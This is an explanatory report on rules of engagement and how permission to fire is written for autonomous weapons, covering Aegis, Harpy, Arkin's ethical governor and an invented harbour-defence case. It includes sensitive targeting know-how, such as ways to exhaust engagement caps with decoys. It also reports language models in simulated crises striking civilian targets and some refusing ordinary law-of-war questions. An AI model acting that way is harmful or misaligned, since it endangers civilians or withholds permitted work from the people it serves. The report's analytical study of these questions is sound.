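# Rules of engagement for autonomous systems and self-authorised use of force

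## What are rules of engagement, and how do they authorise force?

Rules of engagement are orders from a competent authority that set when, where, against whom and how armed forces may use force. That authority is usually a government or a senior military command, but in a coalition it may be the governing body of an organisation such as NATO or the United Nations. The rules also cover actions other than shooting, such as whether a ship may enter certain waters, a patrol may cross a border or a soldier may search a civilian. NATO's definition, quoted in *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (Boddens Hosang, 2021), even includes acts that an opponent might construe as provocative. *Rules of Engagement*, a textbook chapter from the US Military Academy, traces the first such rules to the Korean War, where they made little sense at first to those who fought under them.

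Rules for real operations are generally secret, so outsiders rely on a few documents. The US standing rules of engagement, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued as an instruction in June 2005, govern US forces abroad in peace and war. The Department of Defense (2023) released a heavily redacted version in response to a freedom of information request. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers, explains the same text and treats it as current. Two unclassified handbooks are also meant for use by other states. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides a menu of model rules that any country can adapt. Its four drafters were serving or retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* is a guide to writing national and multinational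 rules for training, exercises, war games and operations.

### Rules of engagement and the law

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, binds every side in a war. It requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. It prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and it requires constant care to spare civilians. Rules of engagement are subordinate to this law but can be more restrictive. For example, a government can set a lower limit on civilian casualties than the law does, or put a lawful target off limits because striking it would reduce support abroad. Cole and colleagues point out that a government cannot use policy to create legal authority for force that the law forbids.

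Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law of armed conflict. A commander may, for example, forbid long-range artillery to fire unless someone is observing the target. Boddens Hosang notes that the law does not require an observer, provided that the gunners take the precautions it does require. The commander's reasons may be political. A battery that fires without an observer may therefore comply with the law and still disobey its rules of engagement, which United States military prosecutors typically treat as violation of a lawful general order. However, rules of engagement that purported to allow an attack on civilians would not make the attack lawful.

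Complying with the rules does not guarantee compliance with the law, partly because of how people write them. The US lawyers' chapter, *Rules of Engagement*, advises drafters to leave out tactics, strategy and safety procedures, and not to restate the law of armed conflict, except perhaps to stress a point that matters to the operation. The resulting text is short and assumes that readers already know the law. Soldiers learn it in training, but anyone who turns the rules into software has to add it separately.

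### Permission, order, capability and responsibility

When an unidentified aircraft appears on the radar of a surface-to-air missile battery, the crew *can* fire if the launcher is loaded, the radar works and the aircraft is in range. This is capability, and it does not mean that a shot would be allowed. The crew *may* fire if the rules in force permit an attack on an aircraft of this kind in this place, but it can still choose to wait, send a warning or save the missile. The crew loses that choice if a superior with engagement authority orders it to fire at this aircraft. Engagement authority is the power to approve an attack on a target, and it is held by a named commander or delegated by one. Responsibility concerns who answers for the missile afterwards, which might be the crew, the officer who gave the order, the commander who set the rules, or several of them together.

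The US standing rules keep some of these apart in their own layout. The enclosure on air operations has one list of conditions under which aircrews may engage an airborne object, and a second list of conditions under which area air defence commanders may direct an engagement. The first is permission to shoot and the second is permission to order a shot. (Censors blacked out both lists before release.)

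An order can also go beyond what the rules permit. Cole and colleagues write that commanders may restrict the rules they have received but cannot authorise their forces to exceed them. If the rules reserve attacks on unidentified aircraft to a regional headquarters, a battery commander's order to attack one does not give the crew permission. Greater capability does not give permission either, so a new missile with twice the range does not enlarge the area in which the crew may shoot. Responsibility is spread the most widely. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US directive on weapons that act with some independence, places duties of care on those who authorise the use of such a weapon, direct its use or operate it.

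### How authority travels down a chain of command

In the US system, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules and may issue further ones for a region or a mission. A combatant commander, the officer in charge of US forces in a large region or for a global function, receives the rules, adds measures and passes the result to subordinates. A task force commander may add more. In an example from the lawyers' chapter, the rules arrive with no limit on unobserved artillery fire, and the task force commander adds one before sending them on to the troops. The Secretary must be told of any such restriction, so that officials in Washington know when units in the field are working under stricter rules than they approved.

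Higher authorities can also keep a decision for themselves. The standing rules require specific approval from the President, the Secretary or a combatant commander for some weapons, tactics and operations. In the Sanremo model, a drafter can add a line to a rule stating that a named level of command retains it. Units then cannot use the rule until that commander approves. Approval may cover a single case or a stated period, area or mission.

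Under the two models, opposite defaults apply when the rules don't cover an action. The Department of Defense describes its standing rules as permissive, meaning that a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it or it needs approval from above. Cole and colleagues chose a restrictive method, under which a commander who finds no rule on a subject must assume that there is no authority to act beyond self-defence. Officers trained in one tradition can probably adjust to the other after a briefing, but the difference would matter a good deal to anyone who had to set a machine's default.

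Rules of engagement can change during an operation. A commander who thinks them unclear or too tight sends a request up the chain of command, and any headquarters along the way may refuse it. If the right authority approves the request, an authorising message comes back down the chain, and the commander issues a further message putting the new rule into effect. Cole and colleagues say that a commander who doubts that the rules suit the situation must ask for a change or clarification at once.

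The new rule then has to reach the people who will act on it. Soldiers often carry a card that summarises the rules, and the US lawyers' chapter suggests either printing each new version on a different colour of card and destroying the old ones, or putting an "as of" date on every card. These steps matter because a unit that misses a message may go on acting in good faith on a permission that no longer exists. Some permissions, such as the US standing rules, stay in effect until someone rescinds them. Others, such as an approval for six hours or for one stretch of sea, can lapse without a new order when the time runs out or the condition is no longer met.

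### Mission and self-defence

The authority discussed so far, to use force to accomplish a mission, comes from superiors, who can limit it for political, military or legal reasons. In armed conflict it often rests on a declaration that a particular force is hostile. After such a declaration, US units may attack members of that force because they belong to it, without waiting for them to do anything threatening, unless they are surrendering or are incapacitated by wounds or sickness. Military lawyers describe this as a shift from conduct to status as the basis for attack.

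The US standing rules base self-defence on the other side's conduct. A unit may defend itself against a hostile act, meaning an attack or other use of force, and against hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent use of force. Both terms also cover force used or threatened to impede the mission. The people on the scene, at any level of command, judge whether force is imminent from the facts they know at the time, and imminent does not necessarily mean immediate. No list of indicators is complete. If time allows, the unit should give a warning and a chance to withdraw. Its response may be more intense than the attack, but the nature, duration and scope of that response should not exceed what is needed to respond decisively. The authority lasts only while the hostile act or intent continues.

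Under US rules, unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their units, and limits on the mission do not affect this. But the same rules let a commander limit *individual* self-defence by members of the unit, so a private may have to hold fire where the unit as a whole could shoot. The Military Academy's *Rules of Engagement* is therefore too broad when it states in its summary that rules of engagement never restrict self-defence. Cole and colleagues report that some other countries allow higher authorities to limit the self-defence of whole units, and that some regard it as a right without any obligation to use it.

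The distinction between using force for the mission and using it in self-defence is also less clear in practice than on paper. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) argues that the 2005 rules are partly responsible. They offer a single standard for using force against people because of their conduct, and many soldiers and lawyers have come to believe that self-defence is the legal justification for their fire in war. If a civilian is planting a roadside bomb, the law of armed conflict allows an attack on him for as long as he takes a direct part in hostilities. A soldier who thinks of the shot purely as self-defence will look instead for an imminent threat, and may hold fire when the law would have let him shoot. There is a separate dispute about whether the idea of self-defence applies to machines at all.

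### Weapons free, tight and hold

Formatted messages are too slow for air defence, so US and NATO forces use three weapons control statuses. A commander can announce a status in a word or two and can vary it by area or type of aircraft. The unidentified aircraft on the battery's radar shows how the statuses differ.

Under *weapons free*, the crew may fire at any aircraft it has not positively identified as friendly, including an unidentified one. Under *weapons tight*, it may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile. Under *weapons hold*, it may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order, even if the aircraft is a known enemy bomber.

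A change from weapons tight to weapons free changes how a unit treats an unidentified aircraft, though the missile, radar and aircraft stay the same. Under weapons tight, the unit must hold fire until it identifies the aircraft as hostile, which gives a silent attacker more time. Weapons free allows it to fire at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly, which endangers a friendly pilot with a broken transponder. An airliner on an ordinary flight remains a civilian object in law under either status. Commanders therefore have reason to reserve weapons free for airspace where they expect no innocent traffic.

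Under the standing rules, identifying an aircraft can involve visual recognition, radio calls, comparison with flight plans, electronic interrogation and analysis of its track. When feasible, a fighter should go up and look. The rules also list possibilities to weigh before firing on an airborne object, even in self-defence: it may be a civilian aircraft, its crew may be lost or in distress, hijackers may have control of it, or the pilot may be trying to defect.

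### Levels of autonomy

The Department of Defense directive of January 2023 distinguishes weapon systems by whether the machine or an operator selects the targets. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let an operator step in and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank candidates and time the shot by itself, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

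Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous depends largely on what counts as a "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A model of tank does not qualify. A weapon sent to destroy any tanks of a certain model it finds is autonomous, because it selects the individual targets within the class the operator chose.

In public debate, people more often speak of a human "in the loop", who must approve each target before the machine attacks, or "on the loop", who watches and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches the first phrase roughly to semi-autonomous systems and the second to operator-supervised ones. But a homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the operator chose the target beforehand and used tactics that make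 it likely the seeker will find nothing else, even though nobody may be able to approve anything once it is in flight. A human on the loop can also have less control than the term suggests. Boddens Hosang observes that the operator of an existing automatic defence system cannot intervene once the weapon has fired, except by shutting the system down to prevent the next shot.

The directive's wording creates a further difficulty. It defines an autonomous weapon by what the system *can* do but a semi-autonomous weapon by what the system *is intended* to do, so one machine may satisfy both definitions. The Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, appears to be such a case. As Just Security describes it, the drone can carry out a whole attack by itself, yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still decide whether to engage each target. The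 directive's approval process goes by intended use, which is sensible for an office that has to sort weapons into categories, but it means that the label "semi-autonomous" may describe what a weapon is permitted to do rather than what it can do.

The directive does not cover mines or autonomous cyber capabilities, such as software that attacks computer systems. Its categories may also change, since Just Security reports that the White House has ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

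Rules of engagement have always been written for people. They set out what a commander or operator may do, and that person has to recognise the situation they describe. Boddens Hosang thinks the classic form can work for autonomous weapons, but that states may eventually have to write rules for particular weapons instead of for the people who operate them.

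## How is permission to fire written for a machine?

A machine that selects its own targets compares sensor readings with stored conditions and fires when they match, whereas a missile crew with permission to fire can still hold back because something about the contact looks wrong. Anyone who wants to limit the machine's use of force therefore has to turn the limits, before it starts, into conditions that sensors, a map and a clock can check. The machine then has standing permission to attack any target that meets those conditions, without anyone approving each attack.

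Permission for a machine to fire usually specifies what counts as a target and what never does, where and for how long the machine may attack, how many attacks it may make, and which events end the permission early. Cherry and Johnson, two officers who taught international law at the US Naval War College, list targets, geographic range, time on station and munitions among the things that rules of engagement can restrict, in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), adds limits on the weapon's effects, a way to deactivate it, and fail-safe mechanisms. Fuel and battery life also set limits, since a drone that can fly for only two hours cannot use all of a six-hour permission.

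### Target profiles

A target profile is the set of sensed features that a machine treats as marking a target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in October 2025, gives examples that include the shape, speed, direction, and infrared or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. A simple mine may respond to weight alone.

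The law allows attacks on military objectives, a category that no sensor measures directly. This matters less for a warship or an incoming missile, which is military by nature and will remain so. A lorry or a bridge becomes a military objective only through its use or intended purpose, which can change while its shape and heat stay the same. The ICRC concludes that users should send autonomous weapons only against targets whose legal status will probably stay stable between activation and strike. It reports that current practice mostly follows this pattern, with missiles, radars and warships as the typical targets.

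Designers have combined a profile with other limits, as the US weapons described in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) show. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, wrote the paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank. One of his examples is CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979 and anchored in deep water. Its sonar ignored surface ships and listened for submarines, and the mine released a homing torpedo when it detected a hostile one. There were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields lay and kept away. Part of the permission therefore depended on charts and on the conduct of friendly crews, and the mine itself could not enforce that part.

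Other weapons search for their targets. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which entered service in the early 1980s, flew towards the estimated position of an enemy ship. If it found nothing there, it searched the area that the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. A ship making 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles after half an hour, a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the circle is four times as large. A longer time window therefore widens the search and makes the weapon more likely to encounter something that resembles the target.

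This risk stopped a later weapon. LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon that the United States developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers, could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles. It attacked anything whose signature matched its library of approved targets. The tests succeeded, but according to CNAS the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it, because they thought the danger of unintended attacks too high, especially over larger areas and longer missions. (The Pentagon's directive on autonomy also has a clause on time and area, which matters most when a weapon loses contact with its operator.)

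Since nobody will review the individual strikes, the ICRC says the person who activates the weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period of its use, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Lawyers disagree about when an attack by such a weapon begins, and the ICRC holds that it begins at activation. CNAS also places the human decision at the start but requires less of it. In its view, a weapon meets the standard of appropriate human judgement if it acts within authorised limits, as part of a sequence tied to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack.

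### Aegis and the Harpy

Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. CNAS classes it as a human-supervised autonomous system. Its automatic mode is for missile raids too large for a human crew to handle. Operators can quickly return it to human control, for example when friendly aircraft are flying nearby.

The crew controls the automation by entering conditional instructions called *doctrine statements*. Each statement pairs conditions, such as a track's range, bearing, altitude, speed and identity, with an action. The action may be to alert an operator, assign an identity to the track or engage it. The actual values are secret, but an invented example is "If an unidentified track is within 20 miles, below 500 feet and approaching from the north at more than 600 knots, engage it."

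Crews prepare statements in advance for the waters and threats they expect, but a statement takes effect only when the ship's commanding officer decides to activate it. *Army of None* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, describes the most automated setting, Auto-Special, in which the ship launches missiles at any track that meets the conditions of an active statement unless someone intervenes. The other settings require a person to act before a launch. A physical switch can also block all firing, whatever the software has computed.

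Statements can build on each other. One may label certain tracks as hostile, and another may have the system engage hostile tracks. A mistake in the labelling statement then leads the system to engage the wrong tracks, though each statement looks reasonable by itself. Reviewers therefore have to examine the active statements together.

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, leaves its operators far less to do after launch. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself when it dives on a target. It detects radar signals and attacks an emitter whose signal matches one in its stored library. The people who launch it don't need to know which radar it will hit, or whether it will find one. Scharre says it can fly for more than two and a half hours. Its permission to fire consists almost entirely of the signal library, the search area and the fuel.

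Air defence radars suit a target profile well because few civilian objects emit the same signals. But the signal does not show what is next to the radar, so the profile matches a mobile radar that an enemy has parked beside a hospital just as well as one in open desert. The mission planner must allow for this when choosing the search area. On an Aegis ship, by contrast, an operator may still notice an airliner's flight path and block the shot.

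### Five contacts in a harbour

An invented case shows how the conditions work together. A harbour-defence system has a radar, a receiver for ship transponders, a thermal camera and small missiles. (A ship's transponder broadcasts its identity and position by radio.) The commander gives the system this permission at 22:00:

*For six hours, the system may engage uncrewed craft within 10 km of the harbour that are closing at over 25 knots and have no transponder. It may make at most four engagements.*

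The radar can measure distance and closing speed, and the receiver can detect a transponder. No sensor measures whether a boat is uncrewed, so the engineers have the software treat a boat as uncrewed if the thermal camera finds no person-sized source of heat. Five contacts come within 10 km during the night.

| Contact | Time | Closing speed | Transponder | Person in thermal image | What it really is | System's action |
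|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22:40 | 38 knots | No | No | Attack drone | Fires |
| B | 23:15 | 28 knots | Yes | No | Harbour pilot boat, crew in the cabin | Holds fire |
| C | 00:30 | 24.7 knots | No | No | Attack drone on an angled course | Holds fire |
| D | 02:10 | 32 knots | No | No | Civilian speedboat, driver under a canopy | Fires |
| E | 04:05 | 38 knots | No | No | Attack drone | Holds fire |

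Contact A is the case everyone had in mind, but the system fires two missiles at it, and the permission does not define "engagement". Three engagements remain if the word means a target, but only two if it means a missile. The ICRC treats each instance in which a weapon selects and engages a particular object as one attack, even if it strikes several times at once, which would leave three. Programmers have to choose a meaning, and they might do so without asking the commander.

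The camera cannot detect the people in contact B's cabin, so contact B depends on its transponder for protection. An attacker could get the same protection by fitting a transponder to a drone.

Contact C is travelling at 35 knots, well over the limit, but at 45 degrees to the direct line to the harbour. Its closing speed is 35 × cos 45°, or about 24.7 knots, so the system holds fire. If the drone boat turns straight towards the harbour at 3 km, it will meet the conditions, and the system will have less than three minutes to stop it. The commander probably meant to cover this boat but excluded it by using the word "closing".

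The speedboat, contact D, meets every condition in the software. International rules require transponders on larger ships but generally not on small pleasure boats, so the lack of one is weak evidence about what the boat is. The driver is going home fast, at night, under a canopy that hides his body heat. Because he is a civilian in a crewed boat, the commander's permission does not cover the shot, but the permission that the engineers encoded does. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the software would pass a test that checked only whether it followed its own conditions.

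Contact E differs from contact A only in its timing. The permission expired at 04:00, so the system correctly holds fire. If the commander still expects drones, someone must renew the permission or approve a shot at this one.

The cap of four never takes effect, but if the profile turned out to match a fleet of returning fishing boats, it would stop the system after four mistaken attacks. However, an enemy who learns the number can exhaust the cap by sending four cheap decoys ahead of the real attack.

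The commander could spare the speedboat, contact D, by raising the speed limit to 35 knots, but that would also let through every drone that approaches at 34. Besides limits on the weapon itself, Boulanin and colleagues suggest controls on its environment and on how people interact with it. The harbour authorities could close the water to small craft overnight and put a barrier across the entrance. An operator could also watch the screen and veto the decision to fire. A boat detected at 6 km and closing at 32 knots would take about six minutes to arrive, which leaves time for a radio call and a searchlight.

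Armed forces already rely heavily on controls other than the target profile. The ICRC reports that most autonomous weapons operate only where there are no civilians or where users keep civilians out, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. It regards mines as the main exception. Commanders seem to have learned that a target profile is a weak safeguard by itself.

A human crew might also have sunk the speedboat. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which mistaken identification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people made most of those mistakes. The machine changes when the mistake happens. A gunner would misjudge the speedboat at 02:10, while looking at it, but with the harbour system the decisive mistake came earlier, when someone accepted the absence of a heat source as proof that nobody was aboard.

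### Rules for the operator or rules for the weapon

Today's operator-oriented rules give a person permission to do something. Boddens Hosang, a Dutch defence ministry lawyer, thinks states may eventually need weapon-specific rules, which would state what a particular system may do with its particular sensors and weapons.

Existing model rules contain part of what this would need. Boddens Hosang notes that the NATO and European Union collections leave blanks marked "DESIG", for "designate", while the Sanremo handbook uses "SPECIFY". A drafter fills in the blanks to suit the operation. The harbour permission could be written as such a rule, with its distance, duration and type of target in the blanks. But the person who receives the completed rule still has to interpret it. A sailor, for example, knows that "uncrewed craft" excludes a boat with a man under a canopy.

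Traditional rules also do not cover technique. Boddens Hosang observes that even a directive on a particular weapon regulates its effects or operational use, not how to work it. A ban on unobserved artillery fire, for example, does not specify how gunners should aim. People can aim in several ways and still obey the same rule. In the harbour system, however, the way the system recognises a target determines whom it will attack, so a technical setting such as the heat threshold has the effect of a rule of engagement.

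Programmers would have to add the unwritten law, including two of the most important conditions, necessity and proportionality. According to Boddens Hosang, rules of engagement do not normally mention these requirements because everyone understands that they apply to every use of force.

Cherry and Johnson see less need for new kinds of rules because, they argue, the US targeting process already controls autonomous weapons adequately. In their account, the rules of engagement come in at the start, along with the commander's objectives and guidance. Staff then check possible targets against the law and the rules, compare the available weapons and estimate the civilian harm from each. The commander approves or rejects the attack, and the unit that will carry it out plans the details. On this view, the heat threshold is a matter for planning and testing. Rules of engagement limit the use of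 force but do not replace military judgement about how to stay within those limits.

The process gives several people a chance to question the harbour system before its use, but this helps only if one of them knows that the system treats "no heat source" as "uncrewed". A reasonable test would be whether changing a setting changes who or what the weapon may attack. If it does, someone with authority over the rules should approve the setting, whatever document it appears in. The drawback is that approval would have to start again whenever a new camera or a software update changed the meaning of an approved rule.

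In *Navigating the Minefield*, Bell (2025) asks for "digitally encoded rules of engagement" in drones that attack within preset parameters, but he does not work out what the encoding would look like. Bell, a US Army colonel, wrote the paper as an Army War College fellow, and it gives his own views.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a way to encode permission to fire in 2007. His technical report *Governing Lethal Behavior* describes an *ethical governor*, a software component that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an action and the weapon that would carry it out. It checks each proposed use of lethal force against a set of constraints and can block it. Arkin took the name from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine from running too fast.

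Arkin divides the constraints into two groups. Forbidding constraints rule out certain actions, and come above all from the laws of war. Obligating constraints identify situations in which the robot's orders and rules of engagement require force. Let *S* stand for the situation as the robot's sensors and software represent it. The condition for permission to fire, PTF, is then:

PTF(*S*) ⇔ (*S* violates no forbidding constraint) and (at least one obligating constraint applies in *S*)

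The robot may fire only if the shot violates no prohibition and at least one obligation applies. A robot with no obligations could therefore never fire. A new prohibition can only reduce the number of situations in which the robot may shoot. Because a new obligation can only increase that number, a reviewer who is short of time should look at the new obligations first.

The design is stricter than ordinary rules of engagement in one respect. Arkin did not want a robot to kill merely because it was allowed to, so he required that it also be obliged to. This leaves much less room for unnecessary killing. But a human crew with permission to shoot can still choose to wait, while the robot must fire when the rules and orders both call for it, unless an operator steps in.

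The operator may cancel a shot that the governor permits or order one that it does not. In logical terms this is an *exclusive or*, because the weapon may fire if either the governor permits the shot or the operator overrides the governor, but not if both happen.

Few people would object to letting an operator stop a robot from firing, but letting an operator force it to fire is harder to defend, because the prohibition being overridden may come from the law of armed conflict, which no commander can waive. Arkin justified this power on the grounds that a human may know something the robot does not, and he wanted the person who overrides to accept responsibility explicitly. An operator who knows that an apparent ambulance is a stolen vehicle packed with explosives would need the override, but an operator who simply wants to fire could also use it.

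A single override button that reverses the governor's current decision can authorise a shot the operator meant to cancel. This happens if the governor withdraws permission just before the operator presses the button. Separate controls for "stop" and "fire anyway" avoid the problem.

The harbour permission is easy to write in Arkin's form. The forbidding constraints rule out boats that carry a transponder or show a person in the thermal image, any target beyond 10 km, any shot after 04:00 and any fifth engagement. The obligating constraint requires the system to engage uncrewed craft that close at over 25 knots. Firing on contact D violates no prohibition and the obligation applies, so the governor permits the shot, reasoning validly from a false description of the situation. A designer could add a prohibition on firing below some level of certainty, but if the certainty comes from the same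 thermal camera, the canopy will defeat that safeguard too.

### Hostile intent and proportionality

Limits on distance and time are easy to program into a governor because people agree on how to measure them. *Hostile intent* is harder, because people on the scene judge it from all the facts they know, while a governor has to be given a list of signs. The programmer might choose high speed, a direct course, silence on the radio and no reaction to a warning light. The speedboat's driver could show all four signs with no hostile intent if his engine is loud and he is looking at his instruments. An attacker could avoid them by approaching slowly and answering the radio.

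The harbour permission doesn't use the term "hostile intent". It uses "closing at over 25 knots" and "no transponder" as proxies for a threat, so the people who set these criteria decide which boats to treat as threats before any boat has appeared. This is defensible in an area that civilians have left, but in a busy harbour those people are in effect deciding what counts as hostile intent there.

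Computers can do part of the assessment required by proportionality, the ban on attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Cherry and Johnson describe the models that US forces use to estimate civilian harm based on the weapon, the target and the conditions. Staff must revise these estimates when conditions change. The commander then judges whether the harm would be excessive.

That last judgement is hard to reduce to a formula because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. A program could compare them only if someone had already decided how many civilian deaths a given advantage justifies. For example, a commander could tell the system to accept no expected civilian deaths when it defends an empty pier and up to two when it defends a fuel depot. The program would apply these limits even on a night when the depot was empty and mattered no more than the pier.

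A designer can replace the judgement with a fixed exclusion, such as a ban on firing at a drone within 300 metres of a vessel with a transponder. The ban protects a ferry from missile fragments, but it also blocks the shot when the drone is heading for the ferry. An exception for drones on a collision course would solve this case, but it would require the system to predict collisions in crowded water. Each exception adds another condition that someone has to measure and test.

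The lawyers disagree about how far this can go. Cherry and Johnson see no legal objection to a system that assesses which precautions are feasible, as long as the commander is reasonably certain that it can do so. The ICRC holds that the legal definitions of a combatant and a military objective require assessments of context and value that no one can reduce entirely to a quantitative formula. Both make the commander answerable for the judgement. They could probably agree on the harbour system if the water were closed and an operator were watching. In open traffic, a commander would struggle to be reasonably certain about contact D, so Cherry and Johnson's looser standard would give much the same answer as the ICRC's stricter one.

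### Can language models read the rules?

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, seem to offer a way around the translation problem. A model can process the commander's sentence as written, including "uncrewed", and its training data covers a good deal about boats, canopies and the law of armed conflict, so engineers would not have to reduce every term to a threshold. Three recent experiments bear on whether models apply such rules correctly.

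In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models know the rules in US texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. They used three families of language models to turn passages from these texts into multiple-choice questions, which human reviewers checked. The final set has 519 questions with three options each, in 12 categories that include weapons control status and hostile intent. The models answered without worked examples. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B, a small open model, to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, compared with about 33% for guessing.

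These are good results for an examination, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. But the questions mostly test whether a model knows what a rule says. In one example, an attack will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which a commander would have to decide.

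Johns and colleagues found that refusals were rare overall, but some models declined to answer questions about weapons control status, apparently because words such as "engage" set off their safety filters. They counted every refusal as a failure. That is fair for a staff adviser, since the officer gets no answer, but for an armed machine it would matter whether the designers had set it to hold fire when the model gave no answer.

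*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to practical application. The researchers built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and had experts in military law annotate each one. The scenarios include human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. Nine models recommended a course of action, and the researchers measured how often the recommendations complied with the law when a legal constraint applied. They also recorded whether the model named the constraint before giving its advice.

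The results varied widely with model size. Leading commercial models stayed broadly within the law, while small models suited to portable hardware at worst broke it in close to 70% of cases. Performance also fell sharply when Li and colleagues compressed the models to fit small computers or removed information from the scenarios. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering reduced violations. These results are awkward for weapons designers, because a drone or missile has little room for the computer a large model needs and little time for long reasoning.

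Knowing a rule also doesn't guarantee following it over a series of decisions. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each, six copies of one model played six invented nations for 14 turns. Each nation could take up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30, from diplomatic messages to strikes on airbases, power stations, hospitals and refugee camps.

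Every model attacked civilian targets in some simulations, from 16.7% to 66.7% of them depending on the model. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 2.5 0.90, but only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically reliable. These strikes were a small fraction of the models' actions, since six nations could take up to 252 in a simulation, but a deliberate strike on a refugee camp is unlawful however rare it is. Expected civilian casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

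Drinkall put general-purpose models, which have since been overtaken, in the role of governments choosing among policies. The harbour system has a narrower task, applying one permission to one boat at a time. A direct test would give a model the commander's text along with radar tracks and camera images, including those of boats like contact D. It would then count both the civilian craft the model attacked and the drones it let through. None of the three experiments did this, so they cannot show whether a language model would have spared the speedboat.

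## May a machine use force in self-defence?

The harbour system could fire only because a commander had given written permission for one night. Self-defence needs no such permission. US commanders have a standing right to defend their units and other US forces in the vicinity, even under weapons hold.

The right of self-defence belongs to the commander, so a machine that fires in self-defence acts on a decision that someone made earlier. Once a commander has ruled that the unit may shoot down missiles aimed at it, the only remaining question is whether a particular radar track is such a missile. If software classifies the track, its classification releases the weapon, either directly or through a crew that has seconds to object. There is little need to judge hostile intent, because a missile flying towards the unit is already a hostile act. But a speedboat or an aircraft may be approaching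 for innocent reasons, so somebody still has to infer its purpose from its behaviour.

### What does an empty vehicle have to defend?

Suppose an armed, uncrewed patrol boat is watching a strait when a fast boat carrying four people heads directly towards it. Firing on the fast boat might protect people nearby, the patrol boat's mission, or only the patrol boat itself.

Force is easiest to justify when it protects people nearby. If a fast boat threatens a crewed launch alongside an uncrewed vessel, the commander may defend the launch with any weapon in range, including one on the uncrewed vessel.

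It is less clear whether a machine may use force to defend its mission. In the US rules, hostile acts include force used to impede a mission, and sinking the patrol boat would end its watch. On that reading, the boat could shoot when nobody is in danger. But nearly every military vehicle has a mission, so the same reading would justify defending an empty boat as fully as a crewed one. The Sanremo handbook's default is more restrictive, so a coalition that shares uncrewed boats would benefit from writing a rule for them.

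The US government plainly expects to defend uncrewed vehicles. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive exempts autonomous weapons from special review by senior officials when they are used to defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. This exemption concerns weapons approval and does not settle when such a weapon may fire, because its users must still follow the applicable rules of engagement.

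Militaries have good reasons to defend an uncrewed vehicle. It may carry the sensor that warns a crewed ship of an attack, and an enemy who captures it may acquire its weapons, codes and software. An opponent who learned that uncrewed vehicles never shoot back could also destroy them at no risk.

The argument against is that a crew may fire on hostile intent, before anyone has attacked it, because waiting could get people killed, whereas a boat with no one aboard can wait. If the people in the fast boat meant harm, the owner loses some equipment, but waiting lets them go home unharmed if they were only lost fishermen.

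A rough calculation shows how much the crew matters. Let *p* be the probability that the fast boat is really attacking, *V* the loss if an attack succeeds, and *H* the harm from firing on innocent people. Suppose that a shot always works, and leave the attackers' own deaths out of the count. Firing then does less harm on average than waiting when:

*pV* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently *p* > *H*/(*H* + *V*)

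For a patrol boat with 20 sailors aboard, counting each life as one, the threshold is 4/(4 + 20), or about 17%. For an empty boat valued at one life, it is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. If the attackers' deaths count too, no degree of certainty justifies killing four people to save the empty boat. Nobody should load such a formula into a weapon, because it requires someone to decide how many lives equipment is worth. But firing the same gun at the same target should require much stronger evidence when there is no crew to protect.

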